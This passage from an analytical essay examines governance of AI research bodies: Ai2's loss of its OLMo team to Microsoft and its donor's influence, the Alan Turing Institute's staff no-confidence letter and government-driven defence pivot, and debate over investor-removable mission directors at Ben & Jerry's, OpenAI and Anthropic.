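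A spokesperson for the Fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the Fund was still developing its broader strategies. The Fund's next large grant fits the unnamed sources' account fairly well. In September 2026 the Fund announced almost $95 million for AI BioDesign, a five-year project to design biological molecules that do not exist in nature, Axios reported in *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026). GeekWire reported that the Allen Institute (a separate bioscience nonprofit that Paul Allen also founded) would receive $46.1 million, the University of Washington $43.8 million and the Fred Hutch cancer centre $4.7 million. Ai2 was not among the recipients. The grant is better evidence of what the Fund favours than of what it has stopped supporting, because a foundation can pay for biology without cutting anything else.

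The size of the Fund for Science and Technology is also a constraint. At its launch, the Fund promised to spend at least $500 million over four years on bioscience, the environment and AI. That averages $125 million a year across all grantees, less than the $145 million Ai2 alone spent in 2024. The promise is a minimum and may not include money for Ai2. If it does, Ai2 would have to shrink or find other donors unless the Fund spends well above the minimum.

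The timing helps in assessing the third explanation, Microsoft's resources. If Hilf's "about six months" is roughly right, he and Farhadi started talking in September 2025, a month after the Fund's public launch. Microsoft did not announce the Superintelligence team until 6 November, in an interview Suleyman gave for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). So the new team probably did not prompt Farhadi to start thinking about leaving, although it may well explain where he went and why so many others followed.

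The list of people who left is consistent with both pressure from the Fund and recruitment by Microsoft. A funder that had become less interested in foundation models would drive away the people who build them, and Microsoft was looking for those people because it wanted to rely less on OpenAI. GeekWire counted only those who joined Microsoft, so its total would leave out anyone who went elsewhere. It would help to know whether Microsoft made offers to researchers who stayed, and what the Fund had told Ai2 about its budget before September 2025.

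Personal ties probably also mattered. Lebrecht had worked with Farhadi at the start-up Xnor.ai and at Apple before she joined him at Ai2. A chief executive who recruits trusted colleagues may strengthen a lab while he is there but make his departure more damaging.

### How Microsoft acquired the team

A company that wants another company's researchers can buy the business and pay its owners. Apple did this in 2020, when it bought Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spin-out that Farhadi had co-founded, for an estimated $200 million. GeekWire counts the sale among the institute's biggest commercial successes. In 2026 Microsoft hired people from Ai2 without buying a business, and nobody has reported any payment to the institute.

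Microsoft wanted the researchers who had made OLMo even though it could already download the model's weights, data and code for free. This is decent evidence that much of a lab's knowledge stays in its team even when the lab publishes everything it can, though Microsoft may have wanted these researchers for their general ability rather than for anything specific to OLMo.

Ai2 paid well for a charity. Farhadi received $2.1 million in 2024, and Hajishirzi received $633,000 in 2023. Microsoft's terms are not public, but unlike Ai2, it can add shares to a salary. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna also kept their professorships at the University of Washington, so they could change employers without giving up their academic posts. Sharing staff with a university helps a nonprofit lab recruit people it could not otherwise attract, but those people also have less to lose by leaving.

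Microsoft had also hired from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so nonprofits are not a special target. But they may be easier to damage. Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's entire staff in 2023, whereas it needed only about ten people to take the core of Ai2's flagship project.

Microsoft is probably less committed to openness than Ai2, which releases more than almost any commercial lab. The comparison on safety is less clear. Suleyman says his team is pursuing "safer, controllable, more capable AI systems", but nobody can yet judge the team by its results. Ai2's openness also limited the damage from losing the team. A closed lab that loses a team may be left with models that nobody there fully understands, and outsiders cannot help. Anyone, including Ai2's next hires, can still study OLMo and build on it.

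### The board's ties to the Fund

Ai2's tax returns list Jody Allen as a director in 2024, but not from 2021 to 2023. By November 2026, Ai2's *About us* page also described her as chair of the Fund. Hilf ran Paul Allen's company from 2016 to 2024, according to Future in Review's biography, *Bill Hilf*. The board therefore had a chair, Hilf, who had spent years managing Paul Allen's interests, and a director, Jody Allen, who leads the institute's main donor.

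This is not necessarily bad. Eldar and Ørberg worry less about donors than about investors, and Jody Allen may know better than anyone what her brother intended. The institute's stated mission does not require it to train the largest models, so directors who preferred medicine or conservation would still be following it.

Her two roles can still conflict. As a director of Ai2, she should want it to have steady funding and the freedom to plan, while as chair of the Fund she should want the Fund's money to go wherever it does the most good among many possible grantees. The conflict would come up about once a year under an annual budget, but with each proposal if Ai2 now has to submit them. Neither organisation has said publicly whether she recuses herself when the Fund considers Ai2's requests or when Ai2's board discusses the Fund.

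### Whether a Microsoft executive was still a director

Peter Lee, an Ai2 director and Microsoft vice-president, spoke for the board when it chose Farhadi. Ai2 (2023) quoted him calling Farhadi "the truly rare leader" with experience as an executive, entrepreneur and researcher. Microsoft hired Farhadi away less than three years later.

Lee was certainly a director in 2024, because that year's tax return lists him. The later evidence is weaker and conflicting. His profile on Microsoft's website, *Peter Lee*, still gave his term as "2018-present" in December 2025, and a speaker's biography, MIT Technology Review's *Peter Lee*, placed him on the board in March 2026, the month of the first hires. But people often forget to update such pages. A February 2026 copy of Ai2's *About us* page shows no Microsoft executive among the directors, but it also leaves out Hilf, who was still chair the next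 month, so the list is incomplete. A biography that Microsoft was using in September 2026 names two of Lee's other boards and not Ai2's, though it presents them only as examples.

It is therefore unclear whether Lee was still a director when Microsoft hired the team. Ai2's 2026 tax return should settle this, since private foundations must list everyone who served as a director during the year.

If he was, he would have been entitled to know during the talks that the chief executive might soon be available and that the future of the model-building work was in doubt, which any recruiter would have found valuable. There is no public evidence that Lee passed anything on, and Suleyman's organisation, which did the hiring, is separate from Microsoft Research. Lee's duty of loyalty would still have required him to keep Ai2's plans confidential and to stay out of discussions about Farhadi's future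 or keeping the OLMo team. Neither Ai2 nor Microsoft has publicly explained how it handled the conflict or said that there was none.

Excluding Lee would have had a drawback, because he was probably the director who best understood what industrial AI research costs, the subject the board most needed to discuss. Links between the two organisations have also continued since the hires. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief scientific officer was still on Ai2's scientific advisory board, which advises the institute but does not govern it.

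Lee would have counted as independent under a definition that covers only ties to management and funders. Microsoft had an interest in the institute's staff, but it was neither their employer nor the institute's main donor.

### Leadership and the OMAI project after March

Clark has worked at Ai2 since it opened and was interim chief executive in 2022 and 2023, so he probably knows the institute as well as almost anyone. He was interim chief again in September 2026, according to AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, and Ai2 had announced no permanent successor by the end of November. The search is not unusually slow, since the one that led to Farhadi took almost a year, as Lazowska told GeekWire in 2023. Hilf says the board wants a rare combination of scientific depth, nonprofit management experience and a passion for open science. But an interim chief may find it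 harder to promise senior recruits that the institute will still be building models in five years.

Ai2's largest commitment to open models is the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project. The US National Science Foundation is giving it $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years. Noah Smith, a University of Washington professor who directs language research at Ai2, had been its principal investigator since Ai2 (2025) announced the award, so the project kept its leader when Farhadi's group left. It lost Hajishirzi, a co-principal investigator, and Ai2 does not seem to have announced a replacement. A new computing cluster for OMAI began operating in early May.

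OMAI also gives the institute some protection from its main donor. It brings in about $30 million a year, roughly a fifth of what Ai2 spent in 2024, and the two funders gave the money specifically for open models. Ai2 has promised to keep building them for several more years, whatever the Fund prefers. The institute has replaced some of its dependence on one family's foundation with dependence on a chip-maker, which presumably favors open models because people need chips to run them.

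### What Ai2 has released since

Before the departures, Ai2's main language models were OLMo 3, with 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size), and OLMo Hybrid, which LabIndex dates to March 2026. Ai2's news page lists no successor to either among its releases from August to November.

The institute has kept publishing language research, mostly on smaller models and on tools. In October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models efficiently, and AstaBrief, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes scientific reports with citations. That month it also released *FairStress*, which tests whether models treat demographic groups differently when they explain their decisions. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December, describes a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters, one-eighth the size of OLMo 3. *Nature* published a paper in October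 on the method behind Bolmo, Ai2's models that read text byte by byte. Journals take a long time to publish, so that paper probably reflects the team's strength before March more than its strength afterward.

Olmo-core 3 may be the best sign of another flagship, since a lab that had given up training large models would have little reason to rebuild its software for training them. Clark said in May that the OMAI teams were working on the next generation. Download figures are weaker evidence, because people were mostly downloading things the institute had already made. Farhadi cited more than 33 million downloads when he left, and Ai2 was reporting over 50 million by August.

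Work outside language models seems healthy. Ai2 released a new version of OlmoEarth, which analyses satellite images, and ToyBlocks, a simulated world for training robots. Google is giving the institute about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting climate change (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). The institute is also advertising for staff. Ai2's *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* describes a post in a "reinvigorated partnerships function". Ai2's *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics* sets out plans for 2027 under Dieter Fox, who heads the robotics team. Ai2's *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* is for someone to apply models such as OLMo to data on brain cells.

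The institute has kept its applied programmes and its largest outside grant, and it still publishes openly. It lost most of the known leaders of its flagship model and has not yet shown that it can produce another model of the same standing. The board may not consider that a failure, since its chair had already questioned whether a nonprofit should compete at the largest scale.

A general-purpose OLMo that is at least as large as OLMo 3 and competitive with other open models of its time would be good evidence that the remaining staff had rebuilt the capability. If none appears by the end of 2027, the reason will be harder to establish, because Ai2 lost its model-builders at about the time its main donor was reportedly changing what it would fund. OMAI's separate funding should make the two causes somewhat easier to distinguish. If the project has its money and computers and still produces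 nothing comparable, the loss of staff becomes the more likely explanation.

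## The Alan Turing Institute, 2024 to 2026: staff lose confidence in their leaders

Ai2's model-builders left quietly for another employer. At the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, a group of dissatisfied staff stayed and complained to the trustees, the government's research funder and the charity regulator. OpenAI's staff had signed a letter to get their chief executive back, but 93 people at the Turing signed one in late 2024 saying they had no confidence in their leaders. The Turing's chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation about nine months later, in September 2025, two months after the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had also called for new leadership.

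### Who runs the institute and who pays for it

The institute was founded in 2015 and is based at the British Library. Its legal members are the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which is part of the government's research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). The trustees set the institute's strategy, approve its budget and choose its chief executive.

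The founding agreement gave every trustee a veto. An outside panel objected in EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) that this slowed decisions and over-represented the founding universities, which no longer paid towards core costs. The panel made a "truly independent" structure a condition of further core funding. It mainly meant independence from the universities, and much less from ministers.

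The institute rewrote its constitution in February 2024. Each founding member may still nominate candidates for one seat, but the board decides whom to appoint (Alan Turing Institute, 2024). The board must have at least as many outside trustees as trustees nominated by the founding members. An outside trustee chairs the board and has the casting vote.

Most of the money comes from government, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE*:

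| Year to March | Government grants | Government contracts | Total income | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £35.0m | £2.7m | £51.1m | £39.3m |
| 2023 | £32.1m | £5.6m | £52.5m | £47.3m |
| 2024 | £21.9m | £9.0m | £45.0m | £53.0m |
| 2025 | £24.2m | £12.9m | £49.0m | £58.1m |

In the last of these years, grants and contracts made up about three quarters of the institute's income. EPSRC had awarded it £100 million in core funding over five years from 2024.

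The institute spent more than it received in both 2024 and 2025. Some of this was deliberate, because it was spending project money received in earlier years. But its staff costs rose from £22.6 million to £29.1 million in 2023–24 while government grants were falling, so the trustees had a financial reason to cut back well before any minister wrote to them. Contracts had meanwhile grown almost fivefold. The subsidiary holding the institute's defence and security partnership earned £10.3 million in 2023–24, so defence was already a large part of the business.

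### Two letters and a smaller programme

In March 2023 the institute published its Turing 2.0 strategy, which concentrated on defence and national security, the environment, and health care. The EPSRC panel liked the tighter focus but complained that the institute had not said which existing work would stop. As another condition of funding, the panel required a list of activities to end or repurpose.

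The institute later closed or transferred about a quarter of its projects, BusinessCloud reported. The Guardian's *Staff at UK’s top AI institute complain to watchdog about its internal culture* (2025) listed projects due to close, including work on detecting online harms, inequality in the housing market, how policies such as lockdowns affect health inequality, and social bias in AI. The institute also paused studies of AI's effects on human rights and democracy. It told about 50 people they were at risk of redundancy.

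In early 2024, before most of these events, more than 180 staff signed a letter to their leaders criticising the lack of women in senior posts, after the institute had appointed four men to top roles. At the end of the year, 93 staff signed the letter of no confidence, in which they again raised diversity, along with governance, transparency, the institute's direction and the coming redundancies.

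The institute had more than 400 employees, so a little over a fifth signed the second letter, compared with 97% at OpenAI. The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI's managers had also signed, whereas the Turing's staff were criticising their managers shortly before a round of redundancies. Some staff who agreed with the letter probably didn't sign it. Others may have supported the changes or had no strong opinion, and nobody seems to have published a survey showing how many held each view.

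### The argument about fewer projects

The trustees wanted fewer initiatives, and ones "that deliver impact at scale", according to the institute's statement, quoted in Charity Times' *CEO at governance row hit charity steps down*. The institute had been running more than 100 projects. Its 2025 spending divided by 100 is about £580,000 per project, including rent and administration, which is a small amount for AI research. Academics had also told EPSRC's panel that the institute duplicated universities' work and competed with them for grants. Innes and the chair, Doug Gurr, said they wanted work that "cannot or would not be undertaken by industry or individual universities", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

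This is a good argument for having fewer projects, but choosing which ones to keep takes scientific judgment, and the trustees had little independent help with that. They had stood down the institute's scientific advisory board in 2021–22, intending to re-form it under the new strategy, and had not done so by March 2024. They also lost a second advisory committee, on research and innovation, when the constitution changed. In 2026 UKRI was still recommending that the institute bring back outside scientific advice. So when the trustees approved the closures, they were probably relying on the same executives whose judgment the staff disputed.

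The staff complained about how the leaders ran the institute and about the work it was giving up. An employee quoted in Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) thought a single focus "too narrow", because AI is useful for many national priorities. Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the country needed a body that could give "dispassionate advice" on the ethical use of AI. The closures heavily affected work on AI ethics. Such work seems less likely than defence or medical research to find another sponsor, because a study of bias or online harm may embarrass the companies and departments that could fund it.

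UnHerd (2025) took the opposite view, attributing the complaints to staff aggrieved at losing their projects and at the risk to their jobs. That may well be true of some staff, but it doesn't explain the first letter, which was about appointments. Nor does it refute the criticisms of governance, since EPSRC's panel, whose members had no jobs at stake, had made similar ones.

### The technology secretary's demand

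Kyle wrote to Gurr in July 2025. He wanted the institute to focus on defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (roughly, AI that Britain can build and control itself), and suggested that it change its leadership to match. Staff and the press described the letter as a threat to withdraw funding. According to The Guardian, the letter said the institute should keep receiving the money it needed to carry out reforms, but that ministers could review the longer-term arrangement the following year. That is milder than a threat to withdraw funding, but not by much for a charity that gets most of its income from government.

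The government based its case on value for money. Kyle's department told Times Higher Education that the institute relied heavily on public funds, so it was "fair that we have some kind of input on its future". In an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Lord Vallance, a science minister, said the institute had made progress but still needed to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model.

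A government can choose which research it funds. Calling for new leaders goes further, because the department also described the institute as independent, and English charity law leaves the choice of chief executive to the trustees. The trustees may decide that satisfying the main funder serves the charity's purposes. In March 2024 the institute had £9.8 million in free reserves, slightly more than the £8.2 million it considered enough for six months of operating costs, so trustees who refused Kyle outright would have risked the charity's survival.

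Gurr and Innes agreed to most of what he asked. In a reply published on 15 August, they promised to "step up" defence work and build closer ties with the defence community at executive and board level. Gurr had by then set up a working group of government officials and senior staff, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. But he resisted making defence the only subject, and said some environmental and health research would continue.

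Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reported that Kyle also wanted the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on government money from 2026–27. His demand that it focus on defence could make this harder, because defence research has few customers besides the government and its contractors. If the institute did diversify its income, later ministers would have less power to tell it what to study.

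### The complaint to the regulator

In August 2025, a group of current staff sent the Charity Commission an eight-point complaint. They accused the trustees of failing in their legal duties to provide strategic direction and ensure accountability, not overseeing a series of senior departures and appointments, and not acting on the letter of no confidence. They also alleged a culture of fear, and spending decisions that lacked "evidence of trustee oversight" (quoted by the BBC). They warned that the institute might collapse if the government withdrew its funding.

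The institute answered that someone had already complained to UKRI in 2024, and that an independent investigation had found no concerns. UKRI told Civil Society that it had not investigated, because the institute is a separate legal entity, and had passed the anonymous complaint to the institute's whistleblowing team. The institute therefore seems to have arranged the investigation itself. In the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*, Gurr said that a third party had looked into every concern and found "no substance", but he did not name it. Charities often hire outsiders for this purpose, and the investigators may have been thorough. But without the investigator's name, the terms of reference or a summary, people outside the institute cannot tell how far to trust the finding, or whether it covered everything in the August complaint.

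The staff's concerns about the institute's finances had support from an EPSRC panel with no stake in the dispute. In 2023, the panel found that financial oversight was "not sufficient to provide assurance" about how the institute spent all its public funding, and it struggled to work out from the institute's documents where the core grant went. The panel did not allege misuse of funds, but poor records would make such an accusation hard to prove or rebut. The panel gave no similar support to the claims about a culture of fear.

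Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported on 5 September that the Commission had opened a regulatory compliance case. This is a less serious step than a statutory inquiry and does not imply wrongdoing. The case was still open in late October, and the Commission does not seem to have published a concluding statement since. According to its *Case concluding statements* page, it publishes them only exceptionally for cases below the level of an inquiry, so the absence of one is poor evidence either way about whether the trustees were cleared.

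This outcome is unsatisfying for the whistleblowers, who had no other formal route. They could not sue the trustees or vote them out, and the funder had sent their colleagues' earlier complaint back to the institute. The Commission can act against trustees who neglect their duties, but it does not decide whether a national AI institute should study online safety or submarines.

### New leaders in 2026

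George Williamson took over as chief executive in May 2026. Gurr had left around the end of March for a five-year term as chair of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. In July the institute advertised for a new chair, a paid role that required security clearance and an understanding of what AI means for defence.

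The institute had already advertised in May for at least two more trustees. In December 2025 the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* listed nine, five of them apparently from the founding universities and four, including Gurr, from outside. This left the board one outsider short of the parity the new constitution requires, and Gurr's departure widened the gap. The institute also had a routine reason to recruit, because the other three outside trustees had all joined in August 2020 and its trustees normally serve up to two terms of three years. The advertisement asked for people who could chair the audit and pay committees, which two of those three were chairing in 2024. Replacing them would therefore not imply a judgment on the dispute.

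UKRI published a midterm review of the institute just before Easter. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the scientific work but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, clearer governance, and seats on the board for important stakeholders. The review agreed with Kyle's demand of nine months earlier, but it lends that demand less support than an independent review would, because UKRI distributes the government's money and was already working with ministers to carry out his plan.

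The institute had until September to produce a new plan for independent assessment. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (30 November 2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress". The government does not appear to have withdrawn the core grant.

It is harder to tell how many researchers the institute lost. Three senior directors and the chief technology officer had left by October 2025, but the figure of "about 50 at risk" is not a count of actual redundancies, and it leaves out people whose fixed-term contracts the institute let lapse. The accounts for the year to March 2026, due at the Charity Commission by the end of January 2027, should give a better figure. The institute is hiring again. In September 2026 it advertised for a *Chief Technology Officer*, and in October for a *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*,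 a permanent job paying up to £115,000. That is a good salary for a British charity but a small fraction of what the largest AI companies offer.

### Whose pressure came before each change

| Change | Date | Staff | Government and its funding bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution | February 2024 | No known position | EPSRC's panel made it a condition of funding |
| Fewer, larger projects | Planned in 2023; closures by 2025 | Many objected to the closures and how leaders handled them | EPSRC's panel supported the focus |
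| More defence work | August 2025 | Critics opposed a single focus | Kyle demanded it in July |
| Chief executive's resignation | September 2025 | 93 had declared no confidence in late 2024 | Kyle called for new leadership in July |
| Chair's departure | Spring 2026 | The August 2025 complaint criticised the board he led | No known public demand for it |

Innes said she was leaving because the restructuring was nearly finished and the time was right for someone new. That may be sincere, and chief executives often leave after a reorganisation. But the timing suggests that Kyle's letter mattered more than the staff's, since the trustees had kept her in post through the winter and spring. The complaint to the regulator also came between Kyle's letter and Innes's departure, so the effects of pressure from staff and from the government can't be fully separated. The trustees' minutes from July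 and August 2025 would help distinguish them.

The staff were weak partly because they could not usefully threaten to leave. No large employer had offered to hire them all, and the institute was already trying to cut staff and projects. A researcher who resigned from a programme that the trustees meant to close would have saved the institute a redundancy payment. A lab's need for continuity gives staff influence only if the board wants to keep them, so it protects favoured teams much better than the rest.

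The funder's threat helped the critics, who cited it in their complaint as a reason for the regulator to act. After Innes resigned, they told the BBC that this was a "first step" towards leaders who could command the confidence of both staff and government (BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*). But Kyle, the minister who wanted new leaders, also wanted a programme with even less room for the critics' work. He moved to another department in the month Innes resigned, and the turn to defence still went ahead under his successor, Liz Kendall.

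### How independent the trustees were

The trustees were formally independent of management. No executive sat on the board, and a simple majority could remove the chair. But six of the nine trustees listed in December 2025 had been in office when the board chose Innes, and the trustees had approved the restructuring that staff blamed on her. When they backed her, they were also defending their own decisions. This was not improper, but it made them poor judges of a complaint about her and the restructuring.

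The board was more distant from staff, and the trustees probably had less warning as a result. In 2023, EPSRC's panel had doubted that staff understood the new strategy as clearly as the leadership did. In their 2024 report, the trustees listed the loss of researchers among the main risks and proposed to address it with regular communications, staff surveys and support services. None of these gave researchers a say in which projects survived. An outside scientific board could have questioned researchers directly, and might have told the trustees whether they were hearing ordinary resentment of change or something worse.

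Independence from government was the weakest of the three. Ministers did not appoint the trustees, but they controlled most of the income, and in August 2025 the trustees accepted their main demand within weeks. A private foundation may have the same kind of control over Ai2, but the ministers used theirs much more openly. That openness has some value because Parliament and the press could question Kyle about his letter in a way that nobody can question a private donor.

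Gurr had also been interim chair of the competition regulator since January 2025, and the business secretary appoints that regulator's chair. Kyle became business secretary that September, before Gurr received the permanent post. There is no public evidence that this affected how Gurr dealt with the institute. But the institute classed him as an independent trustee because he did not come from a founding member. That definition does not exclude a trustee whose next appointment depends on ministers.

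The trustees' freedom from the government will be easier to judge from the research they keep. In July 2026 the institute's careers site listed posts in both its defence and its environment teams, so the institute was not working only on defence. In job advertisements that summer, it described its purpose in terms of defence, national security, climate and critical infrastructure. It did not mention health, which Gurr had said would continue. Health projects may survive even if a short description omits them. If they do, and private funders are paying for them, the trustees will have kept some room to disagree with the government.

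## Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic: should investors be able to remove mission directors?

The trustees of the Alan Turing Institute gave way to the minister who controlled most of their income. Directors could be made secure enough to ignore whoever supplies the money, but Fried and Reiter, the legal scholars who studied OpenAI's restructuring, think this is dangerous. They argue that directors who answer to nobody can harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what the directors intend. They cite OpenAI and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's as examples, and prefer the design of Anthropic, where a large majority of stockholders could remove the people charged with protecting the mission.

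### The case against directors nobody can remove

Fried and Reiter use the word "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission.

1. A company can tie directors' pay to profit, but "benefiting society" is too open-ended to reward in the same way.
2. Investors cannot dismiss the guardians, who answer only to themselves.
3. People with neither incentives nor supervision may do too little for the mission, or too much in its name.

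Most critics worry about guardians who do too little. Fried and Reiter warn of another danger, "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also undermine the mission as the guardians themselves understand it. Harm to investors alone would not count as failure, because guardians are supposed to give up some profit.

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians of this kind face investors with sharply different interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Patagonia, the clothing company, also has a mission-minded controlling owner, but it has no outside investors. The drug-maker Novo Nordisk has both a controlling foundation and investors, but their aims mostly coincide. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will deliberately choose guardians whom nobody can remove. They expect any company that does install guardians to add a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority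 of investors dismiss them.

The second premise is too strong for OpenAI. Its investors cannot remove the nonprofit's directors, but those directors do answer to the attorneys general.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board. Nine of its eleven directors chose one another, and only a majority of those nine could remove one of them. They looked after the company's social mission and brand, and could block uses of the trademark that they thought would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive.

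For about twenty years, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their disputes in private. The directors say they stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, which, if true, was at least one success.

In July 2021 the directors decided to end sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The chief executive also promised to stay in Israel under another arrangement, but the directors publicly disowned that promise. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the territories probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

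At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever holdings, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors' attempt to end the sales had led to a settlement that made them permanent. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025. That December Ben & Jerry's ousted the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and set term limits, and most of the independent directors have since left.

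The cost to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, but Unilever had also published disappointing results at about that time. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, which were long enough to include a lot of unrelated news. Fried and Reiter also mention the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, but the Reuters headline they cite for it refers to a "GSK debacle" (Unilever's failed bid for a health-care business) and to the arrival of an activist investor. The sales by state pension funds are better evidence, because those states were applying laws against boycotting Israel.

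The damage to the directors' own cause is clearer, though they gained something. They sued Unilever over the transfer to Zinger. In the settlement, as amended in 2023, Unilever agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or for the farmers' benefit. The directors later complained that Unilever had not kept this promise. They may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding, as Fried and Reiter concede in a footnote, and if so, they partly got what they wanted.

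The two scholars also doubt that the directors were pursuing the company's mission, since the company historically supported causes such as sustainable farming and its articles describe the mission as "nonpartisan". But the articles also mention eliminating injustice in "international communities", so the directors could find support for their decision there. A mission to make AI benefit humanity gives its guardians at least as much room for interpretation.

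### Whether OpenAI failed in the same way

The boards of Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had very different powers. Ben & Jerry's directors could not appoint or dismiss the chief executive, and Unilever could bypass them by selling part of the business. OpenAI's nonprofit board had legal control of the whole company and used it to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The dismissal failed because the staff were prepared to follow him to Microsoft.

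In both cases, investors had no formal power to remove the guardians, but the guardians still lost to people who controlled something the company needed. This weakens the case for giving investors a kill switch, because the guardians' opponents won without one. A kill switch might still have made the defeat quicker and less destructive, or discouraged the guardians from acting in the first place. Fried told Gioino that guardians "don't want to be thrown out", and so will back off when investors strongly object.

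The directors' motives are also uncertain. Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI's board acted "apparently" in part for safety reasons. The directors' own testimony and the WilmerHale review point mostly to a loss of trust in Altman. If the directors wanted a chief executive they could believe, they failed, since Altman came back. Whether they also made OpenAI less safe depends on how its safety work changed afterwards and why.

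Here Fried and Reiter rely heavily on the later departures of safety-minded researchers, which had several possible causes besides the dismissal. If a researcher left because the board had backed down, that would be evidence that directors should be firmer, not that investors should be able to remove them.

Two failures are also a very small sample. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before the public break, and OpenAI's lasted about four after it took in investors. To show that guardians are riskier than ordinary directors, someone would have to count how often investor-controlled boards wreck their own plans. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society.

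According to Gioino, neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted guardians when they started companies after leaving OpenAI. This is consistent with Fried and Reiter's prediction, but most founders would rather not share control anyway, and these two had seen OpenAI's board fire its CEO.

Fried discloses that he worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper. He doesn't name the dispute or the side that called him. The acknowledgments also list Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board in the settlement that restored Altman, among those who commented on the paper, along with scholars of nonprofit control such as Ofer Eldar and Dorothy Lund. These disclosures are a reason to be more careful with the paper's judgments about motives than with facts anyone can check, such as Unilever's transfer of the Israeli business, though they don't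 show that the analysis is biased.

### The opposite criticism: directors who give way

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes its title from a theory that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales published in 2017. They imagine a bidder who offers to buy a listed company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for example by letting it pollute. Shareholders who would prefer the company to stay clean accept the offer anyway, because each knows that a few shares will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control then adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can. A founder can guard against this by taking power away from shareholders, for example with unequal voting rights or a board like a charitable foundation's.

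OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this. The chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Directors who are safe from shareholders may still have to give in to the employees and suppliers it calls superstakeholders, such as their researchers and the few large firms that supply computing power. The chapter expects both companies to drift towards maximising profit.

Both criticisms can be true of the same board. Directors who give way on small matters for years may have little practice in using their power, and few allies when they use it on a large one. But the criticisms lead to opposite advice, because a kill switch restrains directors who would go too far but also makes timid directors more timid.

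There may also be a middle ground between the two. OpenAI's safety committee has twice asked for a model to be delayed, apparently without conflict, and Fried and Reiter accept that some guardians may turn out "just right". It would help to know how often guardians at each company overrule managers and how long those decisions last. If guardians never objected, that would be consistent with the theory of amoral drift, but also with a company that gave them nothing to object to.

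### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. To help its board balance that purpose against other interests, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which a special class of shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is set up so that trustees have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

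Anthropic added new classes of stock for its initial public offering, which it completed in November 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, with some details from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
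|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, including on directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
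| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

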